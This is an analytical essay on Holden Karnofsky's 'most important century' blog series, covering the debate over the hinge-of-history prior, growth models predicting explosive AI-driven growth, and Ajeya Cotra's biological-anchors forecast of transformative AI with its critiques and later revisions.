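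MacAskill calls rapid growth the strongest argument on the other side. When technology advances quickly, people work through possible inventions faster and are more likely to come across one that decides the future. But he points out that this makes the next few thousand years special, not the present in particular. He also thinks people's influence has grown over time because they know more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and knew nothing of existential risk, and we would have wanted that person to save their money for us. By the same reasoning, our descendants may wish we had saved our money for them.

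Two years later, Andreas Mogensen, also at Oxford, replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that MacAskill's wording assumes humanity will survive and spread across the stars, whereas Parfit worried that it might not. If we knew that a trillion trillion people were coming, we would not need to hurry to prevent extinction. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, a random person alive today has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people alive now or later. That possibility alone gives an overall chance of 1 in 77,000, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

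Mogensen is right that the starting probability depends heavily on how the claim is worded, but his result doesn't establish Karnofsky's figure of 15 per cent. MacAskill and Mogensen both calculate the chance that one person is among a select million, and even in the last generation nearly everybody would fall outside that group. Karnofsky's figure is about whole centuries. Under MacAskill's definition, people who don't know how to use an opportunity also have little influence, however much is at stake. Karnofsky says in his closing post that he doesn't know what most people should do, which supports MacAskill on that point.

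Karnofsky's last reply is that a rule of doubting all such claims would be wrong for people who do live in the most important century. That is true, but the rule would be right for everyone else, which is why MacAskill recommends it. A sensible reader can treat the low prior as a reason to ask for good evidence and still look at what is offered.

### The charge of vagueness

The longest written critique of the series came in 2023 from a former research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had read drafts of the posts there as part of his induction, and was surprised that clever colleagues accepted such a large claim on such informal arguments. Open Philanthropy was among the organisations that supported him while he wrote the critique.

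His main complaint is that Karnofsky never says what would make one century more important than another. Without a measure of importance, a critic cannot compare two centuries or show that this one falls short. The two meanings don't satisfy him either, because Karnofsky mixes his reasons for the claim into the definition. These objections seem too harsh. Humans can stop being the main force in world events only once, or at least very rarely, and the same is true of fixing a galaxy's values. A century in which either happened would have a strong claim to be the most important. But "main force" is vague, and the critic could fairly ask how anyone would recognise the change.

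He also argues that the claim shifts over the series. At first, this "could" be the most important century, which almost anyone can accept. The probabilities come much later, and he suspects that by then each reader has interpreted "could" as whatever degree of belief they have reached.

The critic is most persuasive about the word "wild". He compares it to opening with "what I'm about to say might sound crazy, but", which warns listeners that their disbelief is naive before they can examine it. The word also makes the view exciting, and he worries that idealistic young people will adopt the view to feel that they live at a decisive moment. Before giving readers much evidence, Urban had similarly explained why they would scoff. Karnofsky at least tries to turn the feeling of wildness into probabilities that a sceptic can dispute.

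The critic thinks Karnofsky responds to the low starting probability only by listing signs that the times are unusual. Fast growth matters only if it makes transformative AI more likely, and Karnofsky doesn't show that it does. The gap is real, but MacAskill's point about working through inventions faster partly fills it. The critic adds that when the future is very uncertain, AI could arrive much later than expected as easily as much sooner, so uncertainty alone cannot support a date within this century.

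The critic also mocked Karnofsky for claiming to examine strange possibilities "with as much rigor as possible". A commenter replied sharply that the critic had misread the sentence. On the summary page, Karnofsky uses those words to describe a mindset he developed at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and does not say that the blog posts meet that standard. The critic stood by his paraphrase because Karnofsky goes straight on to say that he has invested a lot in examining the "most important century" thesis. The commenter was right about what the sentence says. Still, a newcomer who reads it will probably trust the posts more, even though the detailed work is in the reports behind them.

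The two sides also disagree about how much the title matters. Karnofsky writes that he chose it mainly as "a wake-up call", and that he would still think the general idea "importantly right" if he were right about the radical future but wrong that this century is the most important. The critic saw this as dodging criticism, since Karnofsky kept using the phrase. In early 2023 Cold Takes published posts on how governments, AI companies and job-seekers could "help with the most important century". Another reader had suggested the plainer claim that AI will be a very big deal, because several more revolutions of the same size might follow it. Karnofsky replied that "extraordinarily important century" would not convey the strength of what he meant.

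Karnofsky is right that his practical advice doesn't depend on how this century ranks against others. If AI has a good chance of transforming the world within decades and could do great harm, people should prepare for it whether or not a later century matters more. That is also a reason to prefer this plainer claim about AI. With the stronger title, he has to answer MacAskill's full objection to defend a claim the rest of the series doesn't need.

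### Karnofsky's ties to AI companies

In the acknowledgements on the summary page, Karnofsky thanks his wife, Daniela Amodei, for reading the earliest and "least readable" drafts. He also credits her brother Dario Amodei, Shulman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano as sources of a huge amount of his thinking. Both Amodeis had worked at OpenAI and were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021, the year of the series. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*.

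A company that builds advanced AI gains when people believe that advanced AI will change everything, so Karnofsky's family had an interest in readers accepting much of his argument. It had less interest in readers accepting the warnings, which might lead to restrictions on the company's products. Karnofsky also tells readers that four of the reports he cites to defend his forecast came from Open Philanthropy, which he was then helping to run. These ties don't affect the arithmetic about atoms, which anyone can redo, but they matter more for the odds in his chain, which are his own judgements, formed largely in conversation with people who funded or did AI research.

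## The Cold Takes argument that automated research would speed up growth

Karnofsky's odds concern PASTA, AI that can do the work of researchers, and the rest of the series depends on what he thinks would happen after it arrives. In the guide to his AI writing on Cold Takes, he says the most central point of the series is that the right kind of AI could speed up progress so sharply that the far future would arrive soon. He builds up to this point by discussing a cartoon machine that copies people, then people made of software, and then AI.

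### Copied people, digital people and PASTA

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky imagines a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that makes fully grown copies of people with the same memories. He asks how it would affect an economy in which some people have far more demands on their time than they can meet. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for co-inventing the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run all the experiments she has no time for, or retrain as physicists and chemists and work together.

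The next post, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, replaces the machine with software. Karnofsky describes a digital person as a computer simulation of a person that lives in a virtual environment and reacts to it just as the original would. Digital people could copy themselves and run faster than humans, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster. One of them could make hundreds of copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful and let the others retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly to save money. Somebody unsure about meditation could have a copy try it for years and report back. Karnofsky also warns that whoever controls the environment could program it to return to an earlier state if they were about to lose power.

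The argument about growth doesn't require conscious software or copied brains, since an AI system with no experiences could still design better computers. Karnofsky writes that any technology for duplicating minds and controlling their surroundings would have similar effects, and that he chose digital people because they are easy to picture. Readers know that software is simple to copy, and they know what people can do. A simulated scientist can do science by definition, so Karnofsky can describe the consequences before he has to argue that a machine could think. But some readers will doubt that software could be conscious, or that anyone will ever copy a human brain when nobody has managed it for a worm, and they may reject the whole argument as a result.

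The fifth post, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, introduces PASTA, which Karnofsky defines as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or as many working together. Like other transformative AI, it would not have to be AGI. He first imagines training it on a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", in which it reads papers and designs experiments while human judges score its progress. He calls this wildly impractical and expects something more piecemeal. Some systems might write papers, others might check them or manage the work, and general ones might learn science from textbooks as students do. Developers have since come close to this last approach by training general language models and then improving them at particular kinds of work.

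### How the loop works and why it stopped

In standard economic models, output depends on labour, capital (machines, buildings and energy sources) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital produces. An extra person adds labour and may also have an idea that makes everyone more productive. Where food is scarce, more output also lets people raise more children. This creates a feedback loop in which more resources support more people, who have more ideas, which produce more resources.

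Karnofsky illustrates it with drawings of people and corn. Two units of food support two people. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units, which support eight people. They have eight ideas, each of which multiplies the harvest by only 1.5, and the result is

8 × 1.5<sup>8</sup> ≈ 205

units of food, enough for 205 people with 205 ideas. The harvest grew fourfold in the first round and nearly 26-fold in the second, although each idea was worth less.

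Karnofsky made the later ideas weaker because good ideas may get harder to find, and the outcome depends on how much weaker they become. In a third round, 205 ideas would match the second round's growth if each added 1.6 per cent to the harvest. If each added 1 per cent, the harvest would still grow almost eightfold, but growth would have slowed. In a footnote, he says the population has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, which is much the same condition as for an intelligence explosion.

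People broke the loop by having fewer children as they got richer. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, dates this change in the richer countries to about 1880. New ideas, which had mostly led to more people, then led to richer people instead. The number of researchers kept rising, but ideas also got harder to find, and Davidson explains that these two trends can roughly cancel out and leave growth constant. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900.

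AI researchers would restore the loop because money could buy more of them. A growing economy could build more computers to run them, and their ideas would lead to cheaper computers and more efficient software, so the same money would run even more AI researchers. Unlike human researchers, they would not need twenty years to grow up. Karnofsky argues that earlier computers did not have this effect because they could not do everything needed to have new ideas and get themselves copied more efficiently, so people still limited the pace of progress.

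### An equation that reaches infinity

In exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same however large the economy becomes. The simplest equation for the loop lets the rate rise with size. If *y* is the size of the economy and *t* is time, then

d*y*/d*t* = *s* × *y*<sup>1+*B*</sup>,

which makes the growth rate *s* × *y*<sup>*B*</sup>. The constant *s* sets the overall pace, and *B* measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is greater than zero, the solution is

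*y* = [*sB*(*t*<sub>c</sub> − *t*)]<sup>−1/*B*</sup>,

and *y* goes to infinity at the date *t*<sub>c</sub>.

This happens because each doubling takes only 2<sup>−*B*</sup> times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. The waits between successively better machines shrink in a similar way in an intelligence explosion. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the equation held from then on, the date when output became infinite would depend on *B* as follows.

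| *B* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Infinity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | never |
| 0.25 | 84% | about 2119 |
| 0.55 | 68% | about 2060 |
| 1 | 50% | about 2038 |

Karnofsky interprets the equation's result of infinite output as the fastest growth possible until the economy hits its limits, such as the number of atoms within reach. The equation may stop being a good guide before then.

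The equation has failed once. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 2,000 years of population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, interprets the choice of day as a joke. The day passed with a little over eight billion people alive. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, eight years after the prediction, and then fell by half. The equation had fitted the earlier data well, but it stopped working because people changed how many children they had.

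### Roodman's model of twelve thousand years

Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His data start in 10,000 BC, with four million people living on $400 a year each, and end in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or an early invention affects all later growth. When he ran the model from the beginning, one simulated history took off by 3000 BC and others still had not by AD 5000.

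Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019, the median year in which the model's output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. That probability assumes the model is right, and Roodman found places where it fits badly. When he fitted it to the figures up to 1700 and simulated what came next, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. In similar tests for 1870 and 1913, actual output was higher than in over 90 per cent of the simulations, so the industrial revolution was a sharper break than the model allows. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

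That recent shortfall matters a great deal for the date. In the simple equation, without random shocks, the time left until infinity is

1 ÷ (*B* × the current growth rate).

Roodman's curve reaches infinity in 2047, but the real economy had already fallen below that curve by 2019. To be 28 years from infinity, the economy would have needed to be growing at about 6.5 per cent a year. It was growing at about 3 per cent, which would put infinity around 2080.

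Still, the equation has some economic theory behind it. Robert Solow's growth models produce steady growth because he assumed that technology improves at a steady rate, for reasons outside the model. Roodman instead let societies invest in technology as they invest in factories. Suppose an economy has one unit of each input, including technology, and produces one unit of output. If all the inputs double, output quadruples, since there are twice as many factories and workers and each factory is twice as productive. Reinvesting those four units takes each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36, and the next round takes output to 1,764. Technology has this effect because every factory can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a machine.

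Roodman found that such models either explode or decay, and that steady growth almost never occurs unless the modeler builds it in. When he added an economy that uses up natural resources, output shot up and then collapsed. He concluded that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that AI is the most likely cause of another explosion.

### Davidson's estimate of one chance in ten

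Tom Davidson studied the next step in the argument, whether AI would speed up growth. The fuller version of his research, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times today's rate. The world economy would then double every two or three years. Electrification took Britain and the United States about 70 years, and at ten times the pace it would have taken seven.

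He doesn't trust models like Roodman's for the period after 1880, because they assume that more output still leads to more people. But he thinks they would apply again if AI could replace human workers. He also took models of modern, steady growth and changed one assumption, so that machines could replace workers very effectively. Many of them then predicted explosive growth too. This supports Karnofsky better than Roodman's curve does, because it doesn't depend on guesses about the Stone Age.

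Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10 per cent or more. He gave sufficiently advanced AI more than a 30 per cent chance of arriving in time, and more than a one in three chance of causing explosive growth if it did. He gave at least a 25 per cent chance to the opposite outcome, a world economy growing so slowly by 2100 that it takes around 50 years to double. Karnofsky is less guarded on his Cold Takes summary page, where he writes that standard growth models imply an "economic singularity" from any technology that fully automates innovation. Davidson's models mostly do imply this, but he was much less sure that the real economy would behave like them.

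Other experts were more doubtful. In the survey Davidson found most useful, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year, on average, until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1 per cent. Davidson points out that the organisers had shown them figures only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned AI, and that the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. The survey therefore shows what economists expect by default, but little about how they would answer if told to assume that machines could do all the work.

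### Doubtful figures for early growth

The historical half of the argument relies on estimated rather than recorded figures. Before about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so Roodman's early figures are largely population estimates multiplied by a minimum income. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had commented on drafts of both reports, challenged the smooth curve in an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. In the discussion under the essay, he suggested that growth before modern times may have been a hard-to-describe mess, with a rough limit on its speed in each era.

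Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against a *B* of 1, whereas any value above zero leads to infinity. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and that those episodes might all be over. He also admitted that the data were so bad that his mathematics might offer no more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

The economist Michael Kremer found evidence for the loop that avoids the problem of world totals. He compared five regions that had been cut off from one another and found that their ranking by population in 10,000 BC exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. The odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 120. Davidson notes that some regions also had better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain part of the pattern.

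Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* offers an alternative in case the smooth curve is wrong. Robin Hanson divided history into phases of foraging, farming and industry, each with much faster growth than the last, and estimated that the next phase could double the economy every two weeks or less. Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason for the phases to follow a pattern, and with so few of them the estimate is little more than a guess. He thinks his conclusions would hold without the historical evidence, though with weaker support. That seems right, because the mechanism could work in future even if something else drove growth in the past. But the case would then rest almost entirely on economic models of machines that did not exist when economists designed the models.

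### Harder ideas and slow experiments

The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years, while growth in income per person has at best held steady. This suggests that AI researchers would also find less and less. Davidson replies that his models already include this effect, and that AI workers could multiply even without new ideas. If each one earned enough in a year to pay for another, their number would double every year and pass a thousand times the original after ten years. Research would then speed up even if ideas had become a hundred times harder to find. The reply is convincing as long as AI can do all the work, including making the chips and generating the electricity.

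Karnofsky later decided that this condition was the weakest point of the series. In a follow-up post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he asks what would happen if AI could automate only 99 per cent of research. AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or it might run them and then have to wait for regulators. Even fully automated research might have to wait for natural processes to run their course.

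A ten-year project shows how much this could matter. If two of those years are spent on experiments that can't be sped up, and AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes two years, so research goes five times as fast however clever the AI is. If the economy sped up by the same factor, it would grow at about 15 per cent a year, which is half the rate Davidson calls explosive but enough to double the world economy every five years. The objection is therefore strong against growth that approaches infinity, but much weaker against a great acceleration.

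Karnofsky agrees that his conclusions need extreme automation, but replies that it need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to improve computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, since these could supply ever more energy, materials and computing power. These are all physical industries, though, and he doesn't explain how AI would avoid the delays of building factories, running tests and getting permits. He says he has not made a thorough case, and part of his confidence comes from talking to many people and judging who made the most sense.

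Davidson put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent growth of 30 per cent at less than half, though he admitted that he had spent very little time on the question. He notes that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year between 1979 and 2018, and that a single country willing to remove obstacles might be enough. He also points to bacteria, which can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions. However, neither example required new discoveries, because China was largely adopting methods that richer countries had already worked out, and bacteria in a dish have all their food provided.

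### The debate since 2021

The economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated this argument for several months in a shared document, which Asterisk magazine published as *The Great Inflection?*. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy describes himself as the sceptic of the two, but he accepts that some fairly mainstream growth models imply much faster growth once AI can do any mental work a person can. A sceptic therefore has to say which assumption in those models is false rather than just dismiss the idea as bad economics.

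Economists have not moved closer to agreement since. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe a model of automation from the research group Epoch AI in which growth took off more easily than expected. They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise American output by less than 2 per cent over ten years. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent. Because the range is so wide, the models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

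Some of the disagreement is about whether intelligence, economic growth or both will explode. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil said they were convinced that explosive economic growth was coming but found an intelligence explosion implausible. Both had a stake in the growth claim as founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* forecasts an intelligence explosion and faster science but doubts that the economy could keep up. One of its objections is that the resources people now use could not support thirty times today's output, which growth of 30 per cent a year would reach in 13 years. Karnofsky's argument could hold under either view. He wrote that PASTA might cause explosive progress without an intelligence explosion, and the dangers he describes come from new technology,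 which could arrive before it shows up in measured output.

AI that only assists researchers would speed up research far less than the full automation in these models. Suppose it saved every scientist eight hours of a forty-hour week. A scientist who put all that time back into research would get a quarter more done, which is useful but far from a tenfold speedup. If scientists spent the extra time mostly on new hypotheses, and testing them took as long as before, the main result would be more untested ideas.

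AI research may be an exception to the limit on running experiments, because its experiments run on computers. Choosing experiments well also helps, since a laboratory that needs half as many gets its answer sooner. But good choices don't shorten each experiment, and a medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years whoever designs it. If the loop does start again, it will probably start in AI research and reach fields like medicine later.

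## The Cold Takes forecast of when transformative AI will arrive

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His argument that this could be the most important century depends on the date as well as the mechanism, because if AI first automated research in 2300, a different century would be the important one.

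Karnofsky published the first of four posts on these numbers on 17 August 2021. It is about how strong the evidence for such a forecast has to be. The second is about whether anyone could see transformative AI coming by watching AI improve. The third summarises *biological anchors*, the forecasting method he relies on most. The last compares all the forecasts and explains why there is no expert consensus to appeal to.

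### Starting odds and a survey

Karnofsky compares his claim to a founder's boast that a start-up will be the next Google. Even if the business plan has no obvious flaw, a listener should want good evidence, because very few start-ups become Google. To estimate a similar base rate for AI, he uses a report by Tom Davidson, who asked what someone would predict if they knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded.

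The method extends an old puzzle about how sure you can be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it always has. In the simplest version, a project that has failed for *n* years has a chance of

*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

of succeeding in the next *m* years. AI research began in 1956, so 65 years of failure by 2021 would leave a 19 per cent chance of success by 2036. After 2,000 years of failure, the chance would be less than 1 per cent. Davidson's more careful version gave a best guess of 8 per cent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent.

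Davidson puts the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and Karnofsky puts it at 67 per cent. Karnofsky says that Davidson's figures are lower than his own "but not much lower", which is true for 2036 but not for 2100. To raise Davidson's 2100 figure to Karnofsky's, the evidence about AI has to multiply the odds by eight, which is a substantial factor but far smaller than the ten million that MacAskill asked for.

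In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky (2021) does not expect AI to improve steadily enough to show when transformative AI is coming. He writes that it would be "polite" of AI systems to pass a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to a doctorate, at a steady pace over several decades. But computers beat the world chess champion long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats, and his friends in AI research often disagreed about whether a new result was huge or trivial. He therefore looks for a measurable underlying trend, as a person might predict that water will boil from its temperature before any bubbles appear.

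He also consulted a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, a successor to the survey Urban had used. Its results closely matched his numbers, but the answers were inconsistent. The median date was about 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It was about 2104 for machines that could do AI research, which is one of those tasks, and about 2138 for the automation of all occupations. Karnofsky concluded that the researchers had not thought very hard about the questions, so their agreement with him is weak support for his forecast.

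| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ignoring the details of AI | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Survey of AI researchers (2017) | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors, as Karnofsky reports it | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

### From a brain to a date

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed the biological anchors method in a long draft report that grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. She assumes that developers could train a transformative system by trial and error if they had enough computation. She then estimates how much computation they would need and when somebody will be able to pay for it.

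Her calculation begins with an estimate of how much computation would match what a brain does. Joe Carlsmith made this estimate for a 2020 Open Philanthropy report, using four methods and consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Carlsmith's range as 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. The middle of the range corresponds to about 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, each firing about once a second and doing about one operation each time. Kurzweil's figure of 10<sup>16</sup>, which Urban used, is inside this range.

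Urban stopped there and asked when a computer that fast would cost $1,000. But running a trained system takes far less computation than training it, and Cotra's main advance was to estimate the cost of training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = (FLOP per second) × (seconds per attempt) × (number of attempts).

For the first, Cotra takes 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times the brain's figure, because human designs are often less efficient than evolved ones. She calls the length of an attempt the *horizon*, which is roughly how much experience the system needs to find out whether it did well. That takes seconds for someone learning to complete sentences and can take years for someone learning to run a company. The number of attempts depends on the number of *parameters*, the adjustable values inside a neural network, because larger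 networks need more examples. Cotra expected about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, while GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, had about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>.

The horizon was her greatest source of uncertainty, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long ones. The medium horizon has a median of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Her result for it corresponds to roughly 10<sup>14</sup> attempts:

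10<sup>16</sup> × 32,000 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so this training would have cost 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> dollars, hundreds of times all the wealth in the world. But Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. Together these would cut the cost by about three quarters every two and a half years. She also expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of a large country's economy. With these round numbers, the falling cost meets the rising budget in about 2044, when both are around $400 billion.

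Cotra made the same sort of estimate for several other anchors and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP needed | Cost in 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a human growing up | 10<sup>28</sup> | $10<sup>11</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> | $10<sup>14</sup> | 20% |
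| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | $3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | $3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10<sup>38</sup> | $10<sup>21</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10<sup>41</sup> | $10<sup>24</sup> | 10% |

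The weights add up to 90 per cent. Epoch AI explain in their visual summary that Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs in 32 years, or a billion seconds. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, that is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn much more slowly than children. GPT-3, for example, had already trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She then cut off the lowest values, because companies could already afford that much computation and nobody had built a transformative system with it, raising the median to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

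For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, by the computation per second of all the animals alive at any moment. She treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm performing 10,000 FLOP per second, with 10<sup>21</sup> of them alive at a time. The product is 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Nematodes are so numerous that, by her estimate, they do as much computing as today's entire human population.

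Cotra combined the anchors and estimated a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by the early 2050s. Karnofsky gives the date as 2055 and Alexander as 2052, a negligible difference given that the anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion.

### What readers of the blog saw

Karnofsky told readers that the method depended on several very uncertain estimates and was supported by far less research than climate modelling, which many experts have worked on for decades. He gave reasons why it might predict transformative AI too early or too late, and leaned towards thinking its forecast was too late. He also reported that Cotra's reviewers argued most about her treatment of horizons, which he explained as the difference between tasks that take a second of thought and tasks that take months.

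Most of the numbers are missing, however. Karnofsky reprints a chart with a curve for each approach but says he won't explain the approaches. He gives no weights and no estimate in FLOP. He says better software should make training cheaper, but not how quickly Cotra expected this to happen. He also doesn't mention that she took the rate mainly from one study of image recognition, or that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The date turned out to depend heavily on the rate of software progress and very little on horizons, so a careful reader of the blog would have worried about the wrong input.

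Cotra had asked people not to share her draft widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as posting its main charts on social media. Karnofsky's post gives much more detail than that, but parts of the series do not. For example, the summary page has the heading "PASTA looks like it will be developed this century", which is confident wording for a two-in-three chance.

Karnofsky made further concessions in a follow-up for sceptics, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one giant training run, and he accepted that the method ignores obstacles such as a lack of suitable training data. He used the method only to rule out extreme views. He would be mildly surprised if developers "swimming in compute" by 2060 had not built transformative AI. He would normally put mild surprise at 60 or 65 per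 cent, but he lowered the figure to 50 because the claim carries a burden of proof. His 50 per cent is therefore a personal judgement and not a second calculation, although it is close to Cotra's result. He said he could sympathise with estimates of 10 to 50 per cent by 2036, 25 to 75 per cent by 2060, and a third to 90 per cent by 2100.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the people discussing the forecast were too few and too alike, but thought that waiting for a mature field of experts to examine it could take too long. He hoped that publicity would attract someone who could refute him. He also warned against leaving the question to AI researchers, which he compared to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, written for a contest in finding flaws, judged his probabilities reasonable given the reports behind them, but this could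 not show whether the reports were right.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in his December 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He wrote it as a dialogue between himself, earlier forecasters and an imaginary Open Philanthropy. His main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power and, on that basis, predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached Moravec's figure in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

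Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky thought the mistake was more basic. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People can see that this comparison is silly because they know how brains and chips use energy. They don't know how brains use computation, or how the first AGI will, so they don't notice that the comparison with FLOP may be just as silly.

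Yudkowsky also expected AGI to come from methods nobody had yet invented. Cotra allowed for better algorithms, but only as a steady reduction in the computation needed. Yudkowsky argued that, by this reasoning, researchers in 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with the methods they had and 8 to 16 times the computing power that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo later used. He thought this was plainly false. New methods could in principle delay or hasten AGI, but he thought they would probably hasten it, and he expected AGI well before 2050. He also taunted Cotra, whose forecast date was 32 years away, with Platt's law, which holds that forecasters always put AI thirty years away.

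Karnofsky replied publicly that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, if insect-like abilities had appeared at about an insect's power use, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation did meet these conditions. He agreed that AI methods could change dramatically but saw no reason to be confident that they would by 2040, since neural networks had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs.

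Karnofsky's answer about watts is a good one. Yudkowsky showed that a match with biology proves nothing by itself, but Cotra also had evidence that AI improves with more computation. The dispute over algorithms was harder to settle. Paul Christiano examined it using chess programs. He found that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship at about a fiftieth of the winner's computing cost, while modern hardware would have cut that cost more than a thousandfold, so hardware seemed to matter more. But he added that software looked far more important for matching the play of 2015 programs, because the old programs could barely improve however much computation they had.

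Platt's law is weaker than it sounds. When Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, they followed the law reasonably well only after he removed every prediction later than 2100. The typical remaining forecast was 25 years away.

Alexander did not choose a winner in his 2022 review. Cotra's date was so close to what he already believed that he had little to revise, and he wrote of her report, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". He had also changed several of her inputs to test the forecast, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But he had assumed faster progress in algorithms together with smaller budgets and a slower fall in the price of computation. These changes partly cancelled out, so the test made the forecast look less sensitive to its inputs than it was.

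### Where the numbers went wrong

Alexander returned to the subject on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would advance through enormous data centres and that its progress would be fairly smooth, but the date she forecast now looked about twenty years too late.

Davidson had updated the model in 2023 to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the model's assumptions with data that Epoch AI had since collected. Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about how fast budgets would grow and the price of computation would fall. They had not accounted for companies running each training process for longer. The serious error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected improvements to make each unit of computation about 1.3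 times as effective every year, but the real figure was about 3.

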